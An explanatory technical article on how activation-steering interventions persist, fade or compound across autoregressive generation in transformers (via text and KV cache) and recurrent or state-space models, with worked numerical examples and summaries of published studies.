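# How activation interventions compound over the steps of recurrent and autoregressive generation

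## What it means to intervene on a model that reads its own output

An activation intervention changes a neural network's internal values while the network runs, without changing its trained weights. The most common kind in language models is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). This makes a behaviour such as flattery or refusal more or less likely. Engineers use steering to control models with little computation, and researchers use it to test whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it.

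Language models generate text autoregressively: the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, a sampling rule picks one, and that token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. An activation change at one step can therefore alter the input to every later step. It can also change what the model stores between steps. Over a long answer, the effect may fade, hold steady or grow until the text breaks down, and a test on a single prediction cannot distinguish these outcomes.

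### One generation step

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for the incoming token, its embedding. That vector begins the residual stream at the token's position: a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer as two additions. With h(ℓ, i) for the stream that enters layer ℓ at position i, they are:

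u(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ, i) + Attention(h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, i))

h(ℓ+1, i) = u(ℓ, i) + MLP(u(ℓ, i))

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on position i alone. Only attention brings in other positions. It turns the stream at each position into a key and a value, and the current stream into a query. It compares the query with all the keys so far and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model samples one token and repeats the process at position i+1, starting from that token's embedding.

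Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens never change the streams, keys or values of earlier ones, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains. The model can therefore store old keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the cache holds the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, and it reduces the computation for each step from quadratic to linear in the length of the text. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one pass, then appends one entry per layer for each token it generates.

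A recurrent network has a state of fixed size, s, and at every step it computes a new state from the old one and the incoming token x:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t))

The network makes its prediction from s(t), and the sampled token becomes x(t+1). The new state overwrites the old one and is the only record of earlier tokens. The same description applies to a transformer if its cache counts as its state. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* adopts this view, which makes generation a first-order Markov process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one.

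An intervention's effect on later steps depends on what happens to the contents it altered. An altered cache entry stays exactly as the model wrote it, but the model divides its attention among that entry and a growing number of newer ones. An altered recurrent state passes through F again at every step, and F may shrink or enlarge the alteration.

### Steering vectors

The basic operation of activation steering is one addition:

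h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, and c is a number that sets the strength. (Papers also call c the coefficient or the multiplier, or write it as α.)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made v from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a method they called activation addition. They recorded the model's residual streams at one layer for "Love" and for "Hate", then subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the difference by c, added it to the residual streams of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first position, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. With this steering, a model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The difference has one column for each token of the contrast prompts, so short contrast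 prompts change only the first few positions. The changes there can be very large. For an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at c = 10, the norm of the added vector was nearly ten times that of the residual stream.

A worked example shows how adding activations at some positions affects later ones. The prompt is "I love dogs", preceded by a marker for the start of the text, and each stream is simplified to a single invented number. Just before layer 6, the four streams are −10, 20, 35 and 5. The prompt "wedding" gives −10 for the marker and 36 for the word. Adding these to the first two streams changes the four to −20, 56, 35 and 5. The addition does not change the streams at "love" or "dogs", yet the final value at "dogs" moves from 12 to 15, because attention in the upper layers reads the altered stream at "I".

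Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that later work often cites as Rimsky et al., kept the addition and changed both the recipe for v and the place where it goes. They took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Each question gave two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They recorded the activation a at that letter and averaged the difference over the whole dataset D:

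v = (1/|D|) · Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise that a single pair leaves in. Panickssery and her co-authors added c·v at every token position after the user's prompt in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Activation addition edits only a few fixed positions in the prompt, while contrastive activation addition edits the activations at every generated token. Steering at every position, they wrote, limits how strongly one can steer before the text gets worse, and they suggested that steering at a smaller set of well-chosen tokens might work better.

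### Designs that share one formula

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, put a switch into the formula, which makes the designs easy to compare:

h′(t) = h(t) + m(t)·α·v, where m(t) is 0 or 1

The intervention is every-step steering if m is 1 at every generated token, and one-shot if m is 1 at one early position and 0 from then on.

| Design | Where the change goes | What follows |
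|---|---|---|
| Single-pass test | One or more positions of a fixed input | The researcher reads one next-token prediction and stops |
| One-shot intervention | Prompt positions, or one early token | The model generates freely with no further changes |
| Every-step steering | Each generated position | The model generates freely and receives the same push each time |
| Edit to stored state | The KV cache or the recurrent state | The model generates from the altered store |

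Contrastive activation addition appears in two of these rows because Panickssery and colleagues used the same vectors for both. Their multiple-choice evaluation measured the probability of an answer letter in a single pass. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. They also had the steered models write open-ended answers, which GPT-4 scored. In those answers, every generated token received the vector and was then fed back in as input.

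One-shot interventions are applied at different positions. Turner and colleagues began at the first token of the prompt, and found that later positions gave stronger steering but that changing the last residual stream reliably broke the syntax. Zhu and Zhu begin at that last prompt token, with other models and vectors, so this result does not hold everywhere. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edit stored state instead. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, they add vectors directly to the cached keys and values, once, after the model has read the prompt.

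### Why the additions do not pile up in one place

If a researcher adds c·v at the input to layer 10 of a transformer at every generated position, the additions do not accumulate to 50·c·v in the residual stream after fifty tokens. The usual description of every-step steering can suggest that they do. For example, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) says that the embeddings of all subsequent tokens depend on the steered ones.

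1. At position t the stream starts from the embedding of token t. The model copies nothing into it from the stream at position t−1.
2. Layers 1 to 9 do their work. Their attention reads cache entries from layers 1 to 9, and those entries come from streams below the point of injection. If the text is the same, they are the same as in an unsteered run.
3. At the input to layer 10 the researcher adds c·v, once.
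4. From layer 10 upwards the model computes keys and values from the altered stream and stores them.
5. At position t+1 the stream starts over from a new embedding. It arrives at layer 10 with no trace of the earlier addition and receives its own c·v. Only from there upwards does attention read the altered entries of position t.

When the text is held fixed, steering displaces the activations at the injection point by exactly c·v at every token. Any buildup happens in the layers above, through attention. Steering can also affect the lower layers by changing the text. If it changes the token at position t, layers 1 to 9 receive different input from that token onwards. Steering several layers at once is more complicated because the upper additions apply to activations that the lower ones have already changed.

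Some programs run without a cache and reprocess the whole text at each step. They add the vector to earlier positions again on every pass, but each pass discards the previous pass's residual streams, so the result is the same as with a cache.

In a recurrent network, however, the additions can accumulate. If the researcher adds c·v to the state s itself at every step, each new addition is combined with whatever F has kept of the earlier ones. The amount of accumulation depends on how much F keeps.

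### The text route and the stored-state route

A single intervention on a transformer can influence later tokens in two ways. It can change a generated token, which then becomes input to later steps. It can also alter the keys and values in the cache, which changes later computation even if every visible token stays the same. In a recurrent network, the altered state carries the effect forward, as the cache does in a transformer.

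Researchers can close the text route by teacher forcing, which means running the model on a fixed text so that its outputs never return as input. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own samples, and both routes are open. Turner and colleagues tested a "wedding" vector on GPT-2-XL under both conditions. On fixed sentences from the web, they measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on sentences related to weddings and by 0.994 on the others. In free completions, with the vector at the best layer, the share that mentioned weddings rose from about 2% to over 90%. The two measures have different scales, and a completion offers many chances for a wedding word to appear. But in free generation, the first wedding word the model produces also becomes context for everything after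 it, which cannot happen when the text is fixed.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the routes separately, under the names "text channel" and "hidden-state channel". Their models wrote short passages about two places with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7". During the passages about one zone the researchers added a vector built from descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant states. They left the other zone unsteered. Then they switched the steering off, asked the model to choose a zone, and computed a margin:

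m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The margin was computed twice on identical tokens, first with the cache from the steered run and then with a cache rebuilt by running the same transcript without the steering vector. Any effect of steering on the second margin must come from the words in the transcript. The difference between the two margins gives the contribution of the stored keys and values. In OLMo-2-32B, the main test model, both margins rose with the strength of the steering.

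The model had generated the words in that experiment under steering, so the cache might only have reinforced them. Berg and Kaiser therefore repeated the experiment with passages the model had written without steering, adding the vector only while the model built its cache. The stored-state effect was similar in size and appeared in five of the seven models they tested.

*VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, ran the same kind of replay and found a much smaller effect through the cache. It added vectors only at paragraph breaks, then ran 789 of the resulting answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the additions. For the roughly 1% of tokens directly after a steered break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could reach the other tokens only through the cache, and those tokens changed very little. The two results are compatible.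 Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages and then asked a question about those passages, whereas most tokens in a long chain of reasoning probably depend little on what the model stored at a paragraph break.

Reapplying the intervention at each step is separate from both routes. Zhu and Zhu also distinguish between later tokens attending to edited positions, changed tokens becoming context, and continued steering editing the generated positions directly. If an answer stays cheerful for 500 tokens under every-step steering, that alone is not evidence that the effect of earlier steering persists, because the 500th token was also steered directly.

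### One sentence under three designs

In an invented example, the prompt is "The film was", and the unsteered model continues "slow and sad". At layer 10, the researcher adds a steering vector that points from gloomy towards cheerful text.

In a single-pass test, the researcher adds the vector at "was" and reads the next-token probabilities. Perhaps "slow" drops from 30% to 20% and "lovely" rises from 5% to 15%, which leaves "slow" still more likely. The test ends before the model samples a token, so it measures a shift in only one distribution.

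In the one-shot design, the researcher makes the same addition and then lets the model generate. Suppose it still samples "slow". The text now matches the unsteered run, and the intervention remains only in the keys and values for "was" from layer 10 upwards. The stream for "slow" is unchanged through the first nine layers, but then attention reads the altered entry, and the next word is "but" instead of "and". The intervention can now affect later words through the text as well. If someone deleted the cache and processed "The film was slow but" again without the vector, the model would still tend to continue with praise, because "but" after a complaint usually introduces some.

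Under every-step steering, the researcher also adds the vector at "slow", at "but" and at each word that follows. Suppose the model then writes "lovely". The sentence has already turned cheerful through its words and cache, but the researcher still adds the same c·v to the stream at "lovely" as at "was".

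## One push and a constant push compared

Whether the effect of steering at every token builds up depends on how much of the disturbance at one step survives to the next. If half survives, the effect of a single push is almost gone after ten tokens, and the effect of a constant push levels off at twice the size of one push. If all of it survives, the effect of a constant push grows for as long as the model generates. The algebra is simplest for a recurrent network. A transformer needs separate treatment because its cache keeps old entries unchanged.

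### How a disturbance moves between steps

Take two runs of a recurrent network on the same text. The first has the state s(t). In the second, a researcher has disturbed the state, which is now s(t) + d(t). Both states pass through the update function F, so the next disturbance is the difference between the two results:

d(t+1) = F(s(t) + d(t), x(t+1)) − F(s(t), x(t+1))

For a small enough d, F is nearly linear around s(t), and the difference reduces to a multiplication. If the researcher also adds u(t) at each step, the rule becomes

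d(t+1) = J(t)·d(t) + u(t)

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian matrix J(t) is the change in the i-th number of the new state per unit of change in the j-th number of the old state. The simplification leaves out terms of order d squared, so halving the disturbance cuts the error to about a quarter.

Suppose that J is the same at every step and that the run starts undisturbed. Then:

d(1) = u(0)

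d(2) = J·u(0) + u(1)

d(3) = J²·u(0) + J·u(1) + u(2)

Each push propagates independently, and the total disturbance is their sum. In a one-shot intervention, only u(0) is nonzero, so the disturbance after t steps is J^(t−1)·u(0). Steering with the same u at every step instead gives (I + J + J² + … + J^(t−1))·u, where I is the identity matrix. If the powers of J shrink towards zero, this sum approaches (I − J)^(−1)·u.

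In the linear picture, the response to a constant push is the running total of the response to a single push. A researcher can test this by steering one token, measuring the effect at each later token, and comparing the sum of those effects with the effect of steering at every step. If the every-step effect is larger than the sum, the pushes reinforce one another, and if it is smaller, something limits them.

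### Growth rates and Lyapunov exponents

When J is constant, a typical disturbance eventually changes in size by a factor of about r per step, where r is the largest magnitude among J's eigenvalues. The disturbance therefore fades if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1.

"After enough steps" matters because a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades. A growth rate below 1 rules out unlimited growth, but the disturbance can still become large. In an invented example, the state has two numbers. At each step, the second keeps 90% of its disturbance, while the first keeps 90% of its own and also receives all of the second's. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, yet a single push of 1 on the second number raises the first by 3.9 after about ten steps before the disturbance declines. If the push is repeated at every step, the second number settles 10 above its normal value and the first settles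 100 above.

In a real network J changes with the state and the input, so the relevant quantity is the product of all the Jacobians along the run. Its average growth rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent:

λ = limit, as t grows, of (1/t)·ln(size of d(t) / size of d(0))

Here d(0) is a tiny initial disturbance, and the researcher adds nothing afterwards. The number e^λ corresponds to r: at λ = −0.1 a disturbance shrinks by about 10% per step, and at λ = 0.05 it grows by about 5%. A state of N numbers has N exponents, one for each independent direction of disturbance. The largest exponent sets the long-run rate because almost any disturbance has some component in its direction. When it is close to zero, disturbances neither grow nor decay quickly, a regime that *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) calls the edge of chaos.

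The limit need not exist for every system. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) gives the usual justification, a theorem by Oseledets. If the states visited follow a distribution that the dynamics preserve, and the Jacobians meet some mild conditions, then the limit exists and is the same for all typical runs. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) explain how the theory extends to networks that receive input, provided the input comes from a stationary distribution. They ran a small network from ten different starting states on the same input. When the largest exponent was negative, the activity came to depend only on the input. When it was positive, the runs stayed apart and the spread between them fluctuated.

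These exponents are of limited use for steered text because Vogt and colleagues computed them while feeding fixed sequences into the network. For one trained network, the sequences were 100-character passages from *War and Peace*. Feeding in fixed sequences is teacher forcing, so the exponents describe only the stored-state route. A disturbance that fades quickly under teacher forcing can still make free-running generation diverge if it lasts long enough to change one token.

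The exponents also describe infinitely small disturbances in infinitely long runs, whereas steering vectors are often large and answers are finite. According to *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), a disturbance of finite size may lead to drastically different later behaviour. The paper also states that the Jacobian at one point of a run determines stability only if the state there is a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. A researcher therefore cannot conclude from the eigenvalues at one token that steering is safe for the rest of the answer.

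### The steering-response model

Eshraghi and colleagues reduce the problem to a single number per token. They project the residual stream onto the steering direction and express the result in standard deviations from its typical value. Call this alignment y(t). A higher value means that the activations lie further in the desired direction. Their model of how it changes is

y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + (1 − φ)·b + g·m(t) + noise

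The persistence φ is the fraction of a shift in alignment that remains at the next token. The baseline b is the level at which alignment settles without steering. The gain g is the amount that steering one token adds to the alignment of the next, and m(t) is again 1 at a steered token and 0 elsewhere. The noise has mean zero. Eshraghi and colleagues use the model to prove that a feedback controller, which decides when to steer, is stable.

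To isolate the effect of steering, subtract an unsteered run with the same noise. The baseline and the noise cancel, and the difference D follows the recursion from above with φ in place of J:

D(t+1) = φ·D(t) + g·m(t)

After one push, D is g at the next token and g·φ^k a further k tokens later. Under a constant push, D after n steered tokens is

g·(1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(n−1)) = g·(1 − φ^n)/(1 − φ)

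For φ below 1, this settles at g/(1 − φ). The table uses an invented gain of g = 0.2 standard deviations per steered token.

| φ | One push, 10 tokens later | One push, 100 tokens later | Constant push, after 10 tokens | Constant push, after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | practically 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.000005 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 0.33 | 26 | 2.5 | 522 |

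At φ = 0.5 the effect of the constant push settles at 0.4, and at φ = 0.9 it settles at 2.0, ten times the 0.2 shift from a single push. At φ = 1 earlier shifts don't fade, so the total grows by 0.2 with every token, without limit. At φ = 1.05 each shift grows by 5% per token, and the total passes 500 by the hundredth token.

After ten tokens, the shifts in the last three rows are 1.3, 2.0 and 2.5. In noisy data an experimenter could easily mistake one for another, although the first is most of the way to its final level and the other two will grow without limit. The shift also takes longer to settle as φ approaches 1. At φ = 0.99 the final level is 20, but the shift has reached only about 14.5 after 128 tokens, the longest continuation that Eshraghi and colleagues generated in their tests of toxicity and emotion. A test of that length would show the shift climbing steadily even though the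 process is stable.

Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ is at least 0 and below 1, so the bottom two rows lie outside their model. Their equation is a useful way to frame the question, but they report no estimate of φ or g for either of the two language models they steer, in the main text or the appendix. They also describe the equation as a linear approximation, without guarantees for real text generation.

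Their experimental set-up limits what φ and g can mean. They add the vector at a single layer and measure the alignment there just before adding it, so earlier steering can affect the measurement only through the text. If the text were fixed, g would be zero. In this set-up, the model therefore describes an effect carried by the text, in which steering makes a sad word more likely and a sad word raises the alignment of the next position.

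φ is hard to estimate from ordinary text. If the prompt is about a funeral, alignment with sadness may stay high for 100 tokens because every token depends on the same prompt. Regressing each token's alignment on the previous token's would then give a high φ, even if changing one word had little effect on the next. A cleaner estimate would come from steering one token in many runs and averaging the difference from unsteered runs at each later position.

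The model also assigns the same gain to every steered token, which implies that the average effect depends on how many tokens a researcher steers and hardly at all on which ones. But when Eshraghi and colleagues limited steering to a small share of tokens, choosing the least aligned ones moved the output two to three times as far towards the target as choosing at random.

### Limits on growth

An alignment 522 standard deviations above normal is far outside the range where the linear approximation holds. Real networks contain operations that stop such growth and change J as the disturbance gets larger.

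In a simple recurrent network, each unit's value passes through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, so two states can differ by at most 2 in any unit, whatever the Lyapunov exponent. Vogt and colleagues write the Jacobian of such a network as the recurrent weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of the squashing function. For tanh, the slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.07 at an input of 2. A push that drives a unit towards its limit therefore reduces the unit's sensitivity to further pushes. A disturbance in a chaotic network grows exponentially at first and levels off once the two runs are about as far apart as unrelated states.

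Transformers use normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In the common "pre-norm" design, it rescales the input to each attention or MLP block but not the residual stream itself, as Amo Alonso and Pavone explain in *Controllable AI* (2026). The stream can therefore carry a very large steering vector, but each block receives a copy of the stream rescaled to a fixed size.

Suppose the original stream has length 1 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, with length c. Rescaling their sum to length 1 leaves a component of c/√(1 + c²) along the steering vector and 1/√(1 + c²) along the original stream. At c = 1 both are 0.71. At c = 3 they are 0.95 and 0.32, and at c = 10 they are 0.995 and 0.10. Raising c from 3 to 10 barely strengthens the steering component but removes about two thirds of the remaining original component. Normalisation therefore stops the activations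 from growing without limit, but it doesn't protect the information the model needs to write sensible text.

Eshraghi and colleagues rescale each steered activation to its original length, keep its projection onto the steering vector between 0 and 40, and penalise repeated tokens. With these corrections, their experiments could not have shown the activations growing without limit even if φ had been above 1.

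### The threshold at sampling

Sampling is another source of nonlinearity. The probabilities change smoothly with the activations, but the model passes only one token to the next step. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a push that narrows the gap between the top two candidates without closing it leaves the text unchanged, so it has no effect on later steps through the text. A slightly larger push changes the token, and the model then continues a different sentence.

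A push as small as a rounding error can change which word a model generates. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models under greedy decoding on twelve hardware configurations, varying the type and number of graphics processors and the number of prompts processed together. These settings change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with 16-bit arithmetic the order affects the rounding. In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, each probability shifted by about three percentage points, so "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% and the model chose it instead.

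The effect on whole answers was sometimes large. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the length of the answer to the same problem varied across configurations with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, and accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Both standard deviations fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Answer lengths for two models that do not write long reasoning varied by only about 120 to 210 tokens on these problems, although Yuan and colleagues also capped those answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768. The reasoning models wrote for longer and often had two nearly tied candidates for the next token, so their answers had more chances to diverge.

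A changed continuation is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector has a meaningful effect, because a random disturbance of similar size might have changed the text as much. Researchers can get better evidence by averaging the direction of the change over many runs and comparing it with the average for random vectors.

When a model samples at random instead, a push has some probability of changing the token, rather than changing it only above a threshold. Suppose two runs use the same random numbers, and a single push has a 1% chance of changing the token it acts on. If the researcher steers every token and each has the same independent chance, the texts will have diverged by the hundredth token in 63% of cases and by the four-hundredth in 98%. The constant push in this invented example never grows, yet it almost always produces a different long answer. Errors in the generated text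 can then lead to further errors, but this is separate from the accumulation of pushes in the activations.

The threshold also prevents a direct calculation of Lyapunov exponents for free-running generation. As Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, no gradient passes through the sampling of a token. A tiny change in the probabilities nearly always leaves the token the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one, so that step has no useful Jacobian. Researchers instead have to run the model many times and measure how far the outputs move apart.

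### Lasting entries and shared attention

When the text is fixed, a transformer cannot keep feeding a change back into itself indefinitely, as a recurrent network can. Suppose a researcher steers one token at the input to layer 10 of a 32-layer model. A later token can pick up the change through attention in layer 10, but it can pass the change on to another token only in layer 11 or higher. Each hop from token to token uses at least one layer, so a chain of influence through the cache has at most 23 hops. Only a generated token carries information from the top of the model back to the bottom, so an indefinite feedback loop must run through the text.

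The cache can still carry an effect over long distances because a later token can read an old entry directly. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat attention as a dynamical system whose memory retains almost everything. In state-space models, a kind of recurrent network, the influence of an old token shrinks exponentially with distance, whereas attention has at least some paths whose strength does not decay. But the attention weights at each token must sum to one, so new entries can reduce the weight on an old one.

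A simple illustration assumes that the model divides its attention equally among all entries, after a prompt of 100 tokens and n generated tokens:

share held by entries steered at every generated token = n/(100 + n)

share held by one edited entry = 1/(100 + n)

After 20 generated tokens, the steered entries receive a sixth of the attention. They receive half after 100 tokens and 80% after 400. The share of a single edited entry falls from 0.8% at 20 tokens to 0.2% at 400. If steering changes the value stored in each steered entry by w, the average that attention returns after n generated tokens shifts by w·n/(100 + n). This shift grows as the answer gets longer but never exceeds w.

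Neither curve has the shape the steering-response model predicts. Between 20 and 400 tokens, the single entry loses about three quarters of its share, while a push that fades at φ = 0.9 would shrink by a factor of more than 10^17. Dilution is much slower than exponential decay, so a one-shot change to the cache can remain available throughout a long answer.

Real models spread attention far from equally across entries. An entry can receive almost no attention for hundreds of tokens and then receive most of it when a query matches its key. Steering can also change the keys so that they attract or repel attention. The shares above therefore describe the case where nothing makes an entry stand out. They also exclude the text route, which can preserve the effect of a brief push after its cache entries no longer matter. Zhu and Zhu found that a short period of steering could still affect the format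 of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning, but they did not determine which route carried the effect.

The results in *VERS* are consistent with a repeated push that neither fades nor builds up. In one test on 120 mathematics questions, steering was applied at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, or 3–5% of tokens. From the sixth paragraph to the fiftieth, 39–47% of unsteered paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt such as "Wait", compared with at most 0.5% of steered paragraphs at every stage of the answer. A random vector of the same length left the share at 40–43%, so the effect depended on the direction of the push. The steered share was already near zero in the early paragraphs, so this measure could not show whether the effect strengthened later. However, repetition fell over the steered answers and paragraphs stayed about the same length, which is evidence against gradual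 damage.

The small share of steered tokens may explain that stability. By contrast, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that with contrastive activation addition in 20-turn conversations with a persistent cache, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended subject fell from 36% to 10% as the model entered repetition loops. Both altered cache entries and repetitive text had accumulated by then, and the scores alone cannot separate their effects.

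## Interventions on the state of recurrent networks

A recurrent network has no cache of past tokens, so an edit to its state lasts only as long as later updates preserve it. Trained networks preserve some directions of the state for hundreds of tokens and clear most others within a few, so how long an edit lasts depends heavily on its direction. Evidence for this comes from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use gates to control what the state keeps, and more recently from Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models.

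### Early edits to LSTMs

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict Amazon reviews one byte at a time. One unit alone could classify film reviews by sentiment with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When they fixed this unit at 1 or −1 at every step of generation, the network generated positive or negative reviews, respectively. The negative reviews still contained some positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

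The researchers overwrote the unit at every byte, so the change could neither fade nor build up in that unit, and the experiment does not show how long a single edit lasts. When the network read ordinary reviews, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of the current passage, so the text that followed a single edit would probably have overridden it.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) edited an LSTM's state once per sentence. The LSTM often chose the wrong verb form when several words separated the subject from the verb, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". They trained classifiers to predict from the state whether the verb should be singular or plural. Just after the subject, they shifted the state slightly towards the correct answer, then let the network process the rest of the sentence normally. The classifiers could still detect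 the correction at the verb, six tokens later, and in some parts of the network the signal had grown. Accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense variants.

In the sentence about the estimate, the wrong form "suggest" was slightly more likely than "suggests" before the edit, with log-probabilities of −5.70 and −5.75. After the edit, "suggests" was more likely, at −5.69 compared with −6.44 for "suggest". The log-probabilities of "in" and "2003", which come between the edit and the verb, changed by less than 0.03. The text was fixed, so only the state could have carried the correction to the verb. An edit can therefore barely affect several predictions and still change which form is more likely in a later one, an effect that a test on the next token alone would miss.

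In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read a whole review and classify it as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 states that barely change when the network receives an empty input. These states lay along a single curve. A word such as "delicious" moved the network's state along the curve, and neutral words left it roughly where it was. The curve is an approximate line attractor, meaning that states off the line return to it quickly, while states on the line stay where they are.

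Near any point on the line the network is almost linear, and an edit d splits into modes that shrink at different rates. After k tokens, it has become

Σ λ(a)^k · (ℓ(a)·d) · r(a), summed over all modes a

Here λ(a) is the mode's eigenvalue, ℓ(a)·d is how much of the edit lies in that mode, and r(a) is the mode's direction in the state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this formula for the effects of words, but the same algebra applies to an edit. They expressed each eigenvalue as a time constant, 1/|ln|λ||, which is the number of tokens it takes the mode to shrink to 37% of its size. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the others faded faster.

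The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, an edit along the slowest mode would keep 84% of its size, an edit along a mode with a time constant of 100 tokens would keep 17%, and one with a time constant of 10 tokens would almost vanish. The effect of a constant push along the slowest mode would still be growing almost in proportion to the number of tokens at the end of the review. These predictions come from a linear approximation of networks that classify text and do not generate it.

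*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) suggests why some edits last longer than others. It describes a small network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" affected only the next word and "not" affected the next four. The network stored sentiment in a nearly permanent mode, and it stored the influence of those two words in modes that decayed on matching timescales. If language models behave similarly, an edit to verb number should fade after the verb, while an edit to tone could last much longer.

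### Gates in state-space models

Mamba is a state-space model. Each of its layers has its own state, which it updates by

s(t) = A(t)·s(t−1) + B(t)·x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input at token t. B(t) controls how the layer writes that input into the state, and A(t) controls how much of the old state remains. As Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, set out, A(t) is diagonal and equals exp(Δ(t)·A). The entries of A are negative and the step size Δ(t) is positive, so every entry of A(t) is a gate between 0 and 1.

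Suppose a researcher adds d(0) to the state of one layer and then keeps the text fixed. The layers below never receive the edit, so the inputs x(t) are the same with and without it. The writes cancel, and only the product of the gates remains:

d(t) = A(t)·A(t−1) ⋯ A(1)·d(0)

In an LSTM, multiplying Jacobians gives this kind of result only for small edits, whereas in a Mamba layer the result is exact for an edit of any size because the update is linear in the state. The formula does not extend to the layers above, because they receive altered inputs, which can change their gates and writes.

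After 100 tokens, a gate of 0.99 leaves 37% of an edit, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 0.003%. Both values are realistic. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports typical step sizes between about 0.01 and 0.1. For an entry of A equal to −1, the ends of that range correspond to gates of 0.99 and 0.90.

The step size also depends on the token. With the same entry of −1, a step size of 3 gives a gate of 0.05, which removes 95% of the edit in one step. An edit could therefore persist through many unimportant tokens and then almost disappear at a single token that resets that part of the state.

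RWKV-7 replaces the separate gates with a matrix. *DREAMSTATE* (2026) gives its update, which in simplified notation is

s(t) = s(t−1)·[diag(w) − κᵀ(a⊙κ)] + vᵀk

The vector w shrinks each channel, as Mamba's gates do, and vᵀk adds new content. The subtracted term removes further content along the direction κ, which changes from token to token. An edit along κ can therefore fade much faster than it would under w alone, but the subtraction does not affect an edit at right angles to κ.

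The same decay occurs when researchers adapt a model by training its initial state instead of its weights. The learned state is set once, before the first token, and by token t it has been multiplied by every gate in between. According to *State-offset Tuning* (2025), the product of these gates tends to shrink, which makes the state's effect inconsistent over time. The paper's alternative adds a learned vector at every token, but only to the copy of the state used to compute the layer's output. The stored state never contains this vector, so within that layer its effect neither fades nor accumulates.

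*S0 Tuning* (2026) used both designs on a model that combines recurrent and attention layers. The every-token version raised the model's score by 27.1 percentage points. The version that sets the initial state once raised the score by less but added no computation during generation. This result may overstate how well a typical one-time edit would persist, because training can select directions that last, while an ordinary steering vector may not.

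### How the text can diverge after the edit has faded

The product of gates applies only while both runs process the same text. If the edit changes a generated token while it is still strong, the later inputs differ too. With primes for the edited run, the disturbance becomes

d(t) = A(t)·d(t−1) + [A′(t) − A(t)]·s′(t−1) + [B′(t)·x′(t) − B(t)·x(t)]

A(t) still shrinks the old disturbance, but the other two terms add new disturbance at every step. Different words produce different gates, so the two runs discard different amounts of their old state, and they also write different content into it.

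A transformer can still attend directly to the first changed word hundreds of tokens later, but in a purely recurrent network the trace of that word fades through the same gates as everything else. The difference then persists in the text only if the model keeps producing words that renew it. A change of topic or language can easily persist this way because each new word makes related words more likely, while a changed adjective may have no lasting effect.

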